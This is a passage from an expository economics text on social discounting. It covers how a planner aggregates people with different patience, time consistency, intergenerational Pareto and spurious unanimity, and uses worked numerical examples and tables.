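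Suppose each half is $320,000 and earns no interest. The twins plan in two-year periods, with discount factors of 0.5 for Ada and 0.8 for Bertha, and their instantaneous utility is the logarithm of consumption. Ada then spends half of what she has left in each period, and Bertha spends a fifth. When they turn 70, Ada has $10,000 left and Bertha has about $105,000.

Suppose two planners look at the twins' accounts again after ten years. One reasons that nobody can change the past and that the twins' situation is otherwise the same, so an equal split must still be right. This planner moves about $47,000 from Bertha to Ada. The other stands by the first decision and leaves both accounts alone. Millner and Heal expect most people to agree with the second planner, because Ada should bear the consequences of her own spending and Bertha should not lose money for being careful. Bertha would also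 have had less reason to save if she had expected the transfer.

The first planner is time-invariant and the second is time-consistent. A planner who takes two degrees of patience into account cannot be stationary, and so cannot have both properties, but can still have either one. Jackson and Yariv rule out the time-consistent planner only by assuming that the planner ranks the future with the same function V at every date. Without that assumption, a planner can keep to a plan and still take everyone into account.

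Ada and Bertha both discount exponentially, so each of them has both properties. A planner who keeps either property resembles them in that respect, so we can't use the twins' choices to decide which one the planner should give up. Millner and Heal conclude that this is an ethical decision.

### Weights that keep the plan

Let wᵢ(t) be the weight that the planner gives to type i at date t, and let Uᵢ be type i's discounted total from date t + 1 onwards, as type i will calculate it then. Compare two plans with the same consumption at date t. That consumption cancels, so the planner at date t ranks the plans by Σ wᵢ(t)δᵢUᵢ. One period later, the planner ranks them by Σ wᵢ(t + 1)Uᵢ. The two rankings always agree only if the new weights are proportional to the old ones multiplied by each type's discount factor. Repeating this step from date 0, and scaling the weights to add up to 1, gives

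wᵢ(t) = wᵢ(0)δᵢᵗ / Σ wⱼ(0)δⱼᵗ.

Constantine and Patience also have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. Their weights start equal and change as follows. The last column shows what 15 units next period are worth to the planner at each date, compared with 10 units immediately.

| Periods since the start | Constantine's weight | Patience's weight | Value of 15 next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 9.75 |
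| 1 | 38% | 62% | 10.27 |
| 2 | 28% | 72% | 10.74 |
| 3 | 20% | 80% | 11.12 |
| 5 | 9% | 91% | 11.61 |

With equal weights at every date, the twins planned to wait for the 15 but took the 10 once it was immediate. With the new weights, they still prefer the 15 then, by 10.27 to 10, so they keep to the plan. But the planner is no longer time-invariant. Offered 10 now or 15 next period, the planner takes the 10 at date 0 and waits for the 15 at every later date.

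Changing the weights has the same effect as commitment. The couple who could cash in their investment only once would now wait for the 15 without locking the investment away. Constantine would like this no better than locking it away.

The rule also moves no money between the twins' accounts. With logarithmic utility and no interest, an equal split of the money maximises a weighted sum in which Ada's weight is 5/7 and Bertha's is 2/7. After five periods these weights are 19 and 81 per cent. A planner who uses them to divide the remaining money gives Ada 9 per cent of it, which is exactly the $10,000 she already has.

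Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, derives the same rule from efficiency. In this model a group produces, saves and shares what it consumes, and its efficient plan determines both the weights and the capital for the next period. Each person's new weight equals their current weight times their discount factor, divided by the group's weighted average discount factor. The changing weights therefore describe how any efficient plan looks from a later date. Alcalá calls the process "quite relentless", because a weight that reaches zero stays there.

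### Two readings of the weights

Millner and Heal show that two different attitudes lead to these weights. A planner might think that a person's welfare at any date depends only on what is still to come, and care less and less about Constantine's welfare. Or a planner might count everything since the starting date as part of a person's welfare, and always care equally about both partners. At date t, Constantine's lifetime total is

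his utility from the first t periods + 0.5ᵗ × his total from date t onwards.

Nobody can change the first part, so it doesn't affect any comparison. The second part has the same shrinking multiplier as before. Constantine ranks future streams the same way whether or not his past counts towards his welfare, so we cannot tell from his choices which attitude is right.

Fixed weights can also be interpreted in two ways. In terms of lifetime utility, the planner who gives Bertha's money to Ada increases Ada's weight relative to Bertha's by a factor of 1.6 each period, or more than tenfold in ten years.

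The second reading makes the changing weights seem fairer, because people may enjoy remembering what they did, even though no choice can reveal this, and the date of a bequest is a natural point from which to count. But the weights depend on the date and Ada's discount factor, not on what she actually spent, so they do not hold her responsible for anything. If a thief had taken all of Ada's money on the first day, the planner would still give her about $9,000 of Bertha's savings at 70, exactly as if she had spent everything herself. Miyagishima (2023) connects the case for taking the past into account with theories of equality of opportunity, which hold people responsible for their choices, so a planner who accepts such a theory has to know why Ada's money is gone.

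### Objections to the changing weights

The planner's decisions depend on when the clock started. Take two couples with the same tastes and prospects as Constantine and Patience, one that has just got together and one that has been together for five periods. If each is offered 10 units now or 15 next period, the new couple takes the 10 and the other couple waits. The twins' clock has an obvious starting date, but a couple's could start when they met, when they married or when they opened a joint account, and most governments have no obvious starting date.

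Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra (2020), in *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity*, make the point more generally. Without stationarity, a planner can be time-consistent only if something other than the future affects how they rank future streams. For example, a planner who judges a stream by its worst period can remain time-consistent only by being indifferent between all possible futures once the group has lived through a period worse than anything ahead. Asheim and colleagues see nothing irrational in keeping the same ranking at every date, provided that the planner foresees the resulting preference reversals and chooses the best plan that later planners will actually follow.

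Another objection is that the most patient person ends up in charge. This happens however small the differences in patience, although it can take a long time. If the partners' discount factors were 0.80 and 0.81, the less patient partner's weight would take about 190 periods to fall from 50 to 9 per cent. When consumption is common, Constantine still consumes whatever Patience does and loses only his influence. But at date 5 he cares about the present as much as he ever did. The planner gives him a weight of 9 per cent because, at date 0, he cared little about date 5.

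Hayashi and Lombardi (2020), in *Social discount rate*, doubt that later planners would accept this. They imagine a patient person and a person who cares only about the current day. On day 1, an efficient planner gives each of them some of that day's resources and promises everything from day 2 onwards to the patient one. On day 2, the impatient one wants to consume as much as ever but gets nothing. Hayashi and Lombardi suspect that no planner could carry out this plan, and they see time invariance as a way to ease the tension. They also object that time consistency becomes trivial if the planner's ranking can change with the date, because the planner can choose any ranking on day 1 and stick to it. They are right, since the formula for the weights only carries the initial weights forward without justifying them.

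They also question whether Ada is responsible for her impatience, citing research that links patience to parents' choices and to socioeconomic status. This worry is easy to overlook in Millner and Heal's story because identical twins with equal wealth presumably had similar upbringings.

Later planners may also be different people. Millner and Heal describe a nation that finds enough oil to last for generations. In every generation some citizens favour a high discount rate and others a low one, and those alive at the time decide how much to extract. Later generations have no obvious reason to give their impatient citizens less weight than earlier generations gave theirs. Millner and Heal therefore think that fixed weights describe such decisions better than changing weights, though they do not claim that fixed weights are right.

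### The ant and the grasshopper

Hayashi (2011), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, looks for planners who keep to a plan for reasons that still hold later. The paper starts with Aesop's fable. An ant and a grasshopper each have two units of food in summer. The ant eats one and stores the other, while the grasshopper eats both. In the ancient version the ant keeps the stored unit in winter, but in Disney's version the ants take the grasshopper in and feed him.

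Both endings cause problems. If a time-consistent planner divides the stored unit equally in winter, they must already have preferred this outcome in summer, when it meant 1.5 units for the ant and 2.5 for the grasshopper. If the ant keeps the unit, the planner has to appeal to the past, and a planner who follows an old judgement only because it is old is, in Hayashi's phrase, a "slave" of the past. Hayashi therefore requires each later ranking to satisfy, on its own, the same conditions that made the first one acceptable. These include respect for unanimous preferences and a degree of inequality aversion, which can be zero.

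Two kinds of planner meet Hayashi's conditions. One adds up discounted totals and uses the same changing weights as Millner and Heal's planner, regardless of past utility. The other dislikes inequality and maximises

−Σ aᵢ exp(−λᵢUᵢ),

where Uᵢ is now person i's total from the start, aᵢ is a weight and λᵢ measures aversion to inequality. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, the utility that a person has already enjoyed becomes a multiplier on aᵢ. The more someone has enjoyed, the smaller their weight is from then on. Each period also multiplies λᵢ by the person's discount factor, so the planner's concern about inequality fades.

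In the fable, suppose that nobody discounts, utility equals the amount eaten, and both animals have the same aᵢ and λᵢ. The planner then makes their totals as equal as possible by giving the ant the stored unit, which brings both totals to 2. If frost had destroyed the grasshopper's food before he could eat any, the planner would give him the stored unit, and both totals would be 1. The planner would also treat Ada better if a thief had taken her money than if she had enjoyed spending it. The starting date still matters, because the planner has to decide how far back to count.

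### When each person has their own consumption

Once the twins have their shares, they can carry out the plan without a planner, because each spends her own money. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005) study how such a group discounts the future in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*. In their model, the group receives income it cannot store, divides it efficiently and commits to the whole plan at the start. They treat the group as a representative agent, an imaginary single consumer who ranks streams of total income as the group does.

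An efficient plan maximises a weighted sum of the members' totals. At every moment, a little extra consumption must therefore add the same amount to this sum whoever gets it. If aᵢ is member i's fixed weight and rᵢ is their discount rate, this amount is

aᵢe^(−rᵢt)uᵢ′(cᵢ).

The rate r at which it shrinks over time, when total income is constant, is the group's discount rate. How much each member's consumption has to change depends on their tolerance for consumption fluctuations, Tᵢ = −uᵢ′/uᵢ″, which is high if extra consumption loses value only slowly as consumption grows. The amount above shrinks at the rate rᵢ plus the change in cᵢ divided by Tᵢ. Setting this equal to r gives

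change in cᵢ = Tᵢ(r − rᵢ).

Consumption therefore rises for members who are more patient than the group and falls for the others. Since total income is constant, these changes add up to zero, which means that

r = Σ Tᵢrᵢ / Σ Tᵢ.

The group's discount rate is the average of its members' rates, weighted by their tolerance for fluctuations.

Gollier and Zeckhauser's example has two members, with discount rates of 5 and 20 per cent. Suppose the members share $100,000 a year, start with equal consumption and have logarithmic utility, which makes each person's tolerance equal to their consumption.

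| Year | Impatient member's consumption | Patient member's consumption | Group's discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 12.5% |
| 10 | $18,200 | $81,800 | 7.7% |
| 20 | $4,700 | $95,300 | 5.7% |
| 30 | $1,100 | $98,900 | 5.2% |

The group's rate falls because the patient member consumes more over time and so becomes more tolerant of fluctuations. Gollier and Zeckhauser prove that this happens whenever members have different constant rates and, as is usually assumed, all become more tolerant as they consume more. In their own calculation, the members hardly mind fluctuations, so the impatient one gets nearly everything at first and the patient one nearly everything later. The group's rate drops from almost 20 per cent to almost 5 per cent within about four years, around year nine.

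The patient member's rate does not always prevail. If the patient member cannot tolerate any fluctuation in consumption, only the impatient member's consumption can adjust, and the group discounts at 20 per cent. If each member's tolerance does not vary with their consumption, the group's rate is constant and lies between the members' rates. This doesn't contradict Zuber's theorem, because the representative agent ranks only total income, while the division between the members keeps changing. The constant rate also cannot last, because the impatient member's consumption falls by the same amount every year and eventually reaches zero.

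In the usual case, the impatient member's consumption approaches zero without ever reaching it. Pakhnin describes Truman Bewley's proof that the same thing happens in an economy with complete financial markets, even if people differ only slightly in patience. Everyone except the most patient person borrows to consume more early on, and the repayments then take nearly all of their income. In a model by Robert Becker, people cannot borrow, so the less patient can always live on their wages. The most patient person still ends up owning all the capital, and the outcome is no longer efficient.

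A planner can prevent the drift by giving everyone equal weight at every date and anticipating what later planners will do. According to Pakhnin, Drugeon and Wigniolle showed that such a planner gives everyone equal consumption in each period if people differ only in patience. Differences in patience then affect only how much the group saves. Ada and Bertha would spend equal amounts in each period, although both would be better off if Ada spent more in the early years and Bertha more in the later ones.

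## Generations not yet born: asking more people before the planner must agree

Each of the twins' two planners gave up either time consistency or time invariance. Feng and Ke instead weaken the Pareto condition, which lets a planner keep both properties and a constant discount factor. The impossibility theorems require the planner to agree whenever everyone alive today agrees. Feng and Ke's condition, intergenerational Pareto, requires this only when everyone in every future generation also agrees.

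Intergenerational Pareto demands less of the planner than a rule that counts only the living, because a larger group is unanimous less often. Suppose everyone alive wants to clear a forest that their grandchildren would rather keep. A planner who must follow the unanimous wishes of the living has to clear it, but under intergenerational Pareto the planner may refuse because the grandchildren disagree.

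The condition also removes the conflict over the three-period plan. Constantine and Patience both wanted changes of +41.25, −130 and +100, which a planner with a factor of 0.65 rejected. Suppose each period is a generation, and their children take their places in the second period. If the children have the same discount factors as their parents, Constantine's child values the remaining changes at −130 + 0.5 × 100 = −80, and Patience's child at −130 + 0.8 × 100 = −50. Both children object, so the planner is free to reject the plan.

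### One family line

In Feng and Ke's model, each person lives for one period, cares about the consumption of later generations and ignores the past. Each has one child, who inherits the parent's discount factor and instantaneous utility function. Parent and child still disagree because the child gives full weight to a period that the parent discounts.

The options include lotteries, so Harsanyi's theorem applies to this larger group. A planner satisfies intergenerational Pareto if and only if the planner's total is a weighted sum of the totals of all present and future people, with no negative weights.

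Take Constantine's family, with a factor of 0.5, and a planner with a factor of 0.8. Weights of 1, 0.3 and 0.24 on three generations produce exactly the planner's discounting:

| | Weight | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constantine | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| His child | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| His grandchild | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Planner | | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

In general, if the family's factor is δ₁ and the planner's is δ, the weights are 1, δ − δ₁, δ(δ − δ₁), δ²(δ − δ₁) and so on. A planner with a factor of 0.4 would have to give the child a weight of −0.1. This planner would refuse to give up 9 units now for 20 in the next period, even though Constantine would gain 1 unit and his child 20.

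The planner also keeps to the plan. When the child's generation takes over, the weights on the child and grandchild change from 0.3 and 0.24 to 1 and 0.3, but the ranking stays the same. Constantine ranked the later periods just as his child does, with every value halved, so he added 0.5 to the child's 0.3. The combined weights were therefore 0.8 and 0.24, which are in the same ratio as 1 and 0.3.

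Choosing the planner's discount factor thus means choosing how much weight the living have. If the family line never ends, the later generations' weights add up to (δ − δ₁)/(1 − δ). When the planner's discount factor is 0.8, this sum is 1.5 and Constantine has 40 per cent of the total weight. When it is 0.99, the sum is 49 and he has 2 per cent.

### How later generations cancel the present bias

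If Constantine and Patience have equal weights, adding up the present generation's utilities produces the usual present bias. A planner with a factor of 0.9 can use the two families' later generations to cancel it:

| Weight on utility in | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the present generation | 1 | 0.65 | 0.445 | 0.3185 |
| From later generations | 0 | 0.25 | 0.365 | 0.4105 |
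| Planner's total | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |

Someone born in period 3 cares about period 3 but not about period 2, so Feng and Ke call that person "infinitely patient" between the two. Counting such people raises the planner's discount factor between each period and the next, and the planner can choose their weights so that the factor rises most where the present generation is least patient. Adding more living people would not remove the present bias.

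### How patient the planner must be

Feng and Ke also require the planner to give everyone in every generation a positive weight. Suppose all these people discount exponentially and share one instantaneous utility function, and the horizon is finite. The planner can then meet both requirements if and only if the planner is more patient than the least patient person. For the two families, a discount factor of 0.51 is enough.

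The planner's factor can be this low only because Patience's weight, though positive, can be tiny. Let the planner's factor be 0.6, and let w be Patience's share of the weight on the present generation. She contributes w × 0.8ᵗ to the planner's weight on utility t periods ahead. That weight has to equal 0.6ᵗ, and nobody else can contribute a negative amount, so w can be at most 0.75ᵗ. Her share is therefore at most 5.6 per cent if the horizon extends ten periods ahead, and less than one in a million if it extends fifty. With an infinite horizon, no positive share is small enough, and the cutoff becomes the most patient person's factor.

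Differences in taste have the same effect even with a finite horizon, provided that people's instantaneous utility functions are linearly independent, which is Feng and Ke's condition. Suppose the village has a garden, which only Constantine's family enjoys, and a library, which only Patience's family enjoys, in each period. A planner who cares equally about the two must give Constantine and Patience weights of ½ each, because nobody else cares about present consumption. If the planner's discount factor is 0.6, a unit of enjoyment from the library in the next period must be worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the planner. But Patience's concern for her child already contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the child would need a weight of −0.1.

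This planner would refuse to give up 7 units of enjoyment from the library now for 10 in the next period. Patience would gain 1 unit and her child 10, but the planner would lose half a unit. If the garden were also slightly better in both periods, Constantine's family would support the change too, but the planner would still refuse.

In general, if the planner's tastes give person i a weight of λᵢ, that person's child needs a weight of λᵢ(δ − δᵢ). These weights are all positive only if the planner is more patient than every person. When everyone had the same tastes, the planner could reduce Patience's weight without caring any less about what she enjoyed, but when tastes differ, her weight depends on how much the planner cares about the library.

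The cutoff jumps from the lowest discount factor to the highest even if tastes differ only slightly. When tastes are nearly identical, though, a planner below the new cutoff overrides a unanimous preference only if the planner sees little difference between the options.

Feng and Ke also cover intermediate cases, in which some people share tastes. Suppose two garden-loving families have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, and two library-loving families have discount factors of 0.6 and 0.9. Over a long horizon, the cutoff is the highest of the groups' lowest factors. The lowest factors here are 0.5 for the garden lovers and 0.6 for the library lovers, so the cutoff is 0.6. It would be 0.5 if all four families had the same tastes and 0.9 if their tastes were all linearly independent.

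The results extend to people whose own discount rates fall with delay. They then depend on each person's long-run factor, the limit that the person's discount factor from one period to the next approaches at long delays. Someone who multiplies utility by 0.63 over the first period and by 0.9 over each later one has a long-run factor of 0.9. With linearly independent tastes, any planner whose discount factor is above the highest long-run factor meets the requirements, and any planner whose factor is below it violates intergenerational Pareto if the horizon is long enough.

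Feng and Ke conclude that a discount rate close to zero is justifiable. Their theorem permits such a rate but requires it only if somebody is almost that patient in the long run. If the highest long-run discount factor is 0.8, planners with factors of 0.81 and 0.99 both qualify, although they would make very different choices.

### Whose preferences count

Economists have long disagreed about whether people not yet born should have a say. Marglin, whose work on public investment helped start the subject, thought that a democratic government should reflect only the preferences of its present citizens. *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis* traces this approach to consumer sovereignty, the principle that policy should follow people's own preferences, in this case their preferences between current and future income.

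Marglin's view leaves room for concern about descendants, but it gives later generations no weight beyond what living people give them. He and Sen showed that people who care about later generations may vote for policies more forward-looking than their own private choices. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that, in practice, nobody can ask the unborn how they feel about equity between generations, so researchers end up choosing the discount rate. Feng and Ke address this problem by assuming that children resemble their parents.

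In 1928, Frank Ramsey accepted that individuals discount the future but thought it "ethically indefensible" for a government to discount later generations. His view goes further than intergenerational Pareto, which counts a preference as unanimous only if later generations share it but lets the planner give them very little weight.

Farhi and Werning (2007), in *Inequality and Social Discounting*, give a different reason to count later generations directly. They study families whose needs vary in ways only the families can observe. If only the first generation's welfare counts, an efficient plan makes inequality grow without limit while everyone's consumption approaches zero. If later generations have some weight of their own, inequality stabilizes and nobody stays in misery permanently. The planner is then more patient than the families, again because the child's own weight is added to the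 0.5 from Constantine's concern for his child.

Some philosophers and economists call this double counting, since the child's consumption counts once through the child and again through the father. The economist Debraj Ray replies that parents take real pleasure in their children's happiness, which is as much a part of welfare as any other pleasure. Eden (2024) argues in *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting* that the dispute matters little once past generations count too.

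Suppose a planner gives Constantine's mother, Constantine and his child weights of 1.25, 1 and 0.8, and each parent cares half as much about their child's consumption as about their own. If we leave out the mother, Constantine's consumption gets a weight of 1 and his child's gets 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. If we include her, Constantine's rises to 1 + 1.25 × 0.5 = 1.625. His child's weight is then 0.8 times his, and this would be true whatever weight parents gave their children's consumption, because a parent's concern raises both generations' weights by the same proportion.

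Eden proves this for endless generations and constant population growth, and finds that realistic changes in population growth make little difference. The planner must give enough weight to later generations for the sums to converge. When people care only about their descendants, the planner's factor must therefore exceed the parents', which is also Feng and Ke's limit for a single family. But Eden's planner respects the wishes of the dead, whom Feng and Ke's planner ignores. Eden defends this by imagining a planner who committed to a plan while the mother was alive, so that she could enjoy the prospect, and now carries it out. Without such a commitment, it is harder to see why her wishes should still affect the plan.

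Caplin and Leahy's *The Social Discount Rate* (2004) applies the case for patience to a single life. If people discount the past as well as the future, someone aged 70 may regret how much they spent at 40. Their choices at 40 reflect only their point of view at that age, so a policymaker who also considers their point of view at 70 should be more patient than private citizens.

### Children who differ from their parents

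Feng and Ke (2018), in *Supplement to “Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto”*, relax several of their assumptions. If children inherit their parents' tastes but not their discounting, and tastes are linearly independent, the planner must be more patient than every person in every generation. One exceptionally patient great-grandchild could therefore raise the level of patience required of today's planner, who cannot know about that person.

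Changes in taste are a more basic problem. Suppose a family consists of one person in each generation, and a gardener's child prefers books. Only the gardener cares about present consumption, so the planner's tastes must match the gardener's. In the next period, the planner must also take the child's tastes into account. A planner whose instantaneous utility function never changes cannot do both, however patient the planner is. Feng and Ke solve this by letting tastes depend on the date and assuming that parents value their descendants' consumption exactly as those descendants will. This is a strong assumption, because parents must both predict their descendants' tastes and set aside their own.

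The assumption that people ignore the past matters less. If everyone discounts the past at the same rate as the future, Constantine's child gives Constantine's consumption a weight of ½, and planners for the two families can use any discount factor between 0.8 and 1/0.8 = 1.25. For Constantine's line over three periods, the weights that produce a factor of 0.8 change from 1, 0.3 and 0.24 to 0.8, 0.24 and 0.32. Feng and Ke prove this only for the planner in the first period.

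The impossibility returns if each person's weights grow into the past at the same rate as they shrink into the future. Constantine's child would then give Constantine's consumption twice the weight of their own, and would rank whole streams exactly as he does. Adding descendants cannot remove a conflict among their ancestors if each descendant ranks streams as their own ancestor does.

### When generations overlap

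Real generations overlap, so a patient government has another way to help later ones. Suppose a project would take $100 from parents now and give their children $150 later, when the same money invested in the market would have grown to $200. Caplin and Leahy (2023), in *Missing Participants, Missing Markets, and the Social Discount Rate*, point out that the government can do better by letting the parents invest the $100, then taking $200 from them later and giving it to the children. The parents are no worse off than with the project, and the children get $50 more. A chain of such transfers can reach generations the parents never meet.

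So a government that can move money freely between people has no reason to choose low-return projects for the sake of later generations, however much it values them. This argument is less useful for goods that everyone shares, as in Feng and Ke's model. It does not apply to Caplin and Leahy's single-life case, because a government cannot transfer money between a person's younger and older selves at the same moment.

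Because generations overlap, a discount rate also affects how a planner treats people of different ages today. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) gives an example in which generations are 25 years apart and a planner discounts the welfare of later-born people by 3 per cent a year. People over 50 then count about twice as much as their children and four times as much as their grandchildren. According to *Equity between overlapping generations*, treating everyone now alive equally, whatever their date of birth, requires a rate of zero.

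But equal concern for people's whole lives can mean very unequal consumption at any one time. Eden (2023), in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, considers people who discount their own future at 4 per cent a year and have logarithmic utility. A planner who does not discount later generations would give an 80-year-old only a tenth of a 20-year-old's consumption. This raises the lifetime utility of everyone who has yet to live through both ages, because people care more about their early years. Equal consumption is best only if the planner discounts later generations at 4 per cent too.

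A similar result holds without these particular utility functions, as long as the planner respects how people spread consumption over their own lives. Suppose the market pays 6 per cent a year and the planner discounts future consumption at 1.5 per cent. A dollar given to a 20-year-old can grow to about $33 by age 80. The planner values this as much as $13.50 given to someone who is 80 now. The planner therefore values about $7 for the 20-year-old as much as $100 for the 80-year-old, though Eden's own figure is $6.

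Buhai (2026), in *When Does Social Discounting Favor the Young?*, shows that such comparisons become ambiguous when people of the same age differ in wealth, earnings or access to credit. In one of Buhai's examples, an old person could be compared with either of two young people:

| | Value of an extra dollar to the planner | Value to the person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old person | 6 | 2 | 3 |
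| Young person who needs money more | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Young person who needs money less | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The planner would rather give a dollar to the first young person than to the old one, and to the old person than to the second young one. The ratio, which measures how much priority the planner gives a person apart from their need for money, puts the three in the opposite order. Discounting below the market rate clearly favours the young only when the people compared differ in age but have the same needs and relevant circumstances.

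Even then, the comparisons may not produce a ranking of age groups. Buhai compares people aged 25 to 34 with people aged 45 to 54 in a model economy. In every matched pair, the younger person has the higher priority. But the pairs form separate clusters with no comparisons between them, so someone has to choose the clusters' relative scale. With one such choice, the older group has the higher priority overall, because the two groups are spread differently across the clusters. In the largest cluster that contains both groups, the younger group has the higher priority. If any relative scale is allowed, the discount rate does not determine which group the planner favours.

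## A couple deciding whether to have a child: when agreement should not bind the planner

Feng and Ke let the planner depart from some agreements by counting the preferences of people not yet born. Billot and Qu instead examine why the people already present agree. In *Perfect Altruism Breeds Time Consistency*, they describe a couple, Ana and Bob, deciding whether to have a child. Ana would enjoy a small child but would worry about an adult one. Bob finds small children boring and expensive but would love to have an adult child. Ana is very patient and Bob is very impatient. The table gives their utilities relative to staying childless, using Billot and Qu's figures for a household that weights the two equally.

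| | Small child | Adult child | Discount factor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1.96 | −2 | 0.99 | −0.02 |
| Bob | −1.90 | +18 | 0.1 | −0.10 |
| Household average | +0.03 | +8 | any above 0 | positive |

Neither wants the child, but for opposite reasons. Ana dreads the later years and gives them almost full weight. Bob dreads the early years and gives little weight to the later ones. Yet the child raises the couple's average utility in both periods, so a household that discounts these averages wants the child whatever its discount rate. With unequal weights, the household still wants the child if its discount factor is between Ana's and Bob's and each of them has at least 6 per cent of the weight.

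A planner who adds up their discounted totals would side with the couple, because the sum is −0.12. But this planner's tastes change with the date. Ana's and Bob's tastes count equally in the first period, but Ana's count about ten times as much as Bob's in the second. Billot and Qu rule this out by requiring the planner to use the same instantaneous utility function in every period, though the discount rate may change with delay. If everyone discounts differently and people's tastes are linearly independent, such a planner can satisfy the Pareto condition only by following one person. Accepting present bias therefore no longer avoids dictatorship, as it did when Constantine and Patience had the same tastes.

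### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Billot and Qu call Ana and Bob's agreement spurious, a term they take from Philippe Mongin's work on uncertainty. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), Mongin imagines a poor country with old traditions that could get a free bridge to a fast-modernising neighbour. Some citizens expect the bridge to end the old way of life, and they welcome this. The others think their country is too small to interest the neighbour's businesses, so they expect the bridge to bring a little convenience and leave their traditions alone. Suppose the two groups' utilities, relative to having no bridge, are as follows.

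| | Old ways end | Old ways survive | Chance that they end | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modernisers | +5 | 0 | 0.8 | +4 |
| Traditionalists | −20 | +6 | 0.2 | +0.8 |
| Average of the two | −7.5 | +3 | 0.5 | −2.25 |

Everyone wants the bridge, but a planner who averages both their beliefs and their tastes does not. Ana and Bob's problem has the same structure, with two periods in place of the two possible outcomes and discount weights in place of the probabilities.

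Mongin had proved in 1995 that such conflicts are unavoidable. Suppose that the citizens and the planner all maximise expected utility, each with their own probabilities, and that the citizens differ enough in both beliefs and tastes. If the planner must prefer whatever everyone prefers, the planner has to adopt one citizen's probabilities or one citizen's utilities. If the planner must also side with anyone who cares about a choice when the others are indifferent, no planner can meet both requirements. The proof applies the Pareto condition to at least one case where people agree for the same reasons and at least one where they agree for opposite reasons, and it fails without the second kind of case.

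Mongin also gives a direct argument against respecting spurious agreement. A planner needs reasons for a judgement, and under the Pareto condition these can come only from the people concerned. If their reasons conflict, the planner has no basis for taking either side. This argument doesn't show that the planner should do the opposite of what everyone wants. Billot and Qu go further by saying that Ana and Bob's household should have the child, but that conclusion also relies on averaging the couple's utilities.

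Mongin applies the argument even where nothing is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make poor people's lives easier. Cynics want only the first effect and sentimentalists only the second, but both accept the bridge. Mongin thinks their agreement shouldn't bind the planner here either. His argument covers too many cases, because most bargains work this way. Constantine and Patience both accept the three-period plan with changes of +41.25, −130 and +100, although he likes only the trade that moves utility forward and she likes only the one that moves it back. A planner who ignored all such agreements would often leave everyone worse off by their own standards.

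### Exchanging discount factors

Billot and Qu propose a narrower test. Under their impartial Pareto condition, the planner must agree with a unanimous preference only if it survives every exchange of discount factors. We evaluate each option with each person's tastes and each person's discount factor, including combinations that nobody actually has:

| | With Ana's factor, 0.99 | With Bob's factor, 0.1 |
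|---|---|---|
| Ana's tastes | −0.02 | +1.76 |
| Bob's tastes | +15.92 | −0.10 |

Ana and Bob would both want the child if they swapped discount factors, so their agreement does not bind the planner.

Billot and Qu prove that a planner satisfies this condition if and only if the planner averages tastes and discounting separately:

u = α₁u₁ + … + αₙuₙ and Dₜ = γ₁D₁ₜ + … + γₙDₙₜ,

where Dᵢₜ is the weight that person i gives to utility t periods ahead. The αs and the γs are non-negative, and each set adds up to 1. The argument applies Harsanyi's theorem to all the combinations of tastes and discounting, as if each were a person. To separate the two averages, Billot and Qu assume that everyone agrees that one particular outcome is better than another. We can set everyone's utility to 1 for the better outcome and 0 for the worse one. Over streams that contain only these two outcomes, tastes are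 identical, so the planner's discount function has to be an average of people's discount functions. With equal weights, Ana and Bob's planner has a discount factor of 0.545 and values the child at 0.03 + 0.545 × 8 = 4.39. This is also the average of the four values in the table.

The αs need not equal the γs. A planner could follow Ana entirely on patience and Bob entirely on tastes, and would then value the child at 15.92. Neither Ana nor Bob would be a dictator, but the planner would act on preferences that neither of them holds.

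Billot and Qu reach the same separate averages without these imaginary people. They require the planner to respect actual agreements in only two cases. In the first, consumption never changes over time, so patience can't affect the choice. In the second, everyone gets the same instantaneous utility from everything in the two streams, so tastes can't affect it. The planner can still override Ana and Bob, because their choice involves differences in both patience and tastes.

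### How many periods the agreement may cover

Constantine and Patience have the same tastes, so exchanging their discount factors creates no new combination of tastes and patience. All their agreements therefore still bind the planner. The average of their discount functions is still present-biased.

To get a constant discount factor, Billot and Qu limit the condition further, so that the planner must respect impartial agreement only between streams that are identical after the first two periods. A stationary planner who meets this condition has a constant discount factor and an instantaneous utility function that are each a weighted average of those of the individuals. For Constantine and Patience with equal weights, the discount factor is 0.65.

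The condition can also cover more periods if the planner gives up stationarity for the early ones. The table shows the planner's discount factor from each period to the next, with equal weights.

| Agreements cover | Periods 1 to 2 | Periods 2 to 3 | Periods 3 to 4 | Periods 4 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two periods | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| First three periods | 0.65 | 0.685 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
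| First four periods | 0.65 | 0.685 | 0.716 | 0.716 |
| All periods | 0.65 | 0.685 | 0.716 | 0.741 |

The second row is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, with a constant factor of 0.685 and an extra factor of about 0.95 on everything after the present. Each further period the condition covers makes the planner more present-biased. *Stationary altruism and time consistency* (2025), the published version of Billot and Qu's work, again finds that a society of time-consistent people can stay time-consistent without a dictator only by limiting the comparisons the Pareto condition covers.

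The planner in the first row rejects the three-period plan that Constantine and Patience both want. With more periods, the planner can override an agreement that matters much more. Suppose a change would give the couple 10 units now, cost them 150 after four periods and give them 500 after ten:

| | Now | After 4 periods | After 10 periods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constantine | +10 | −9.4 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
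| Patience | +10 | −61.4 | +53.7 | +2.2 |
| Planner with a factor of 0.65 | +10 | −26.8 | +6.7 | −10.0 |

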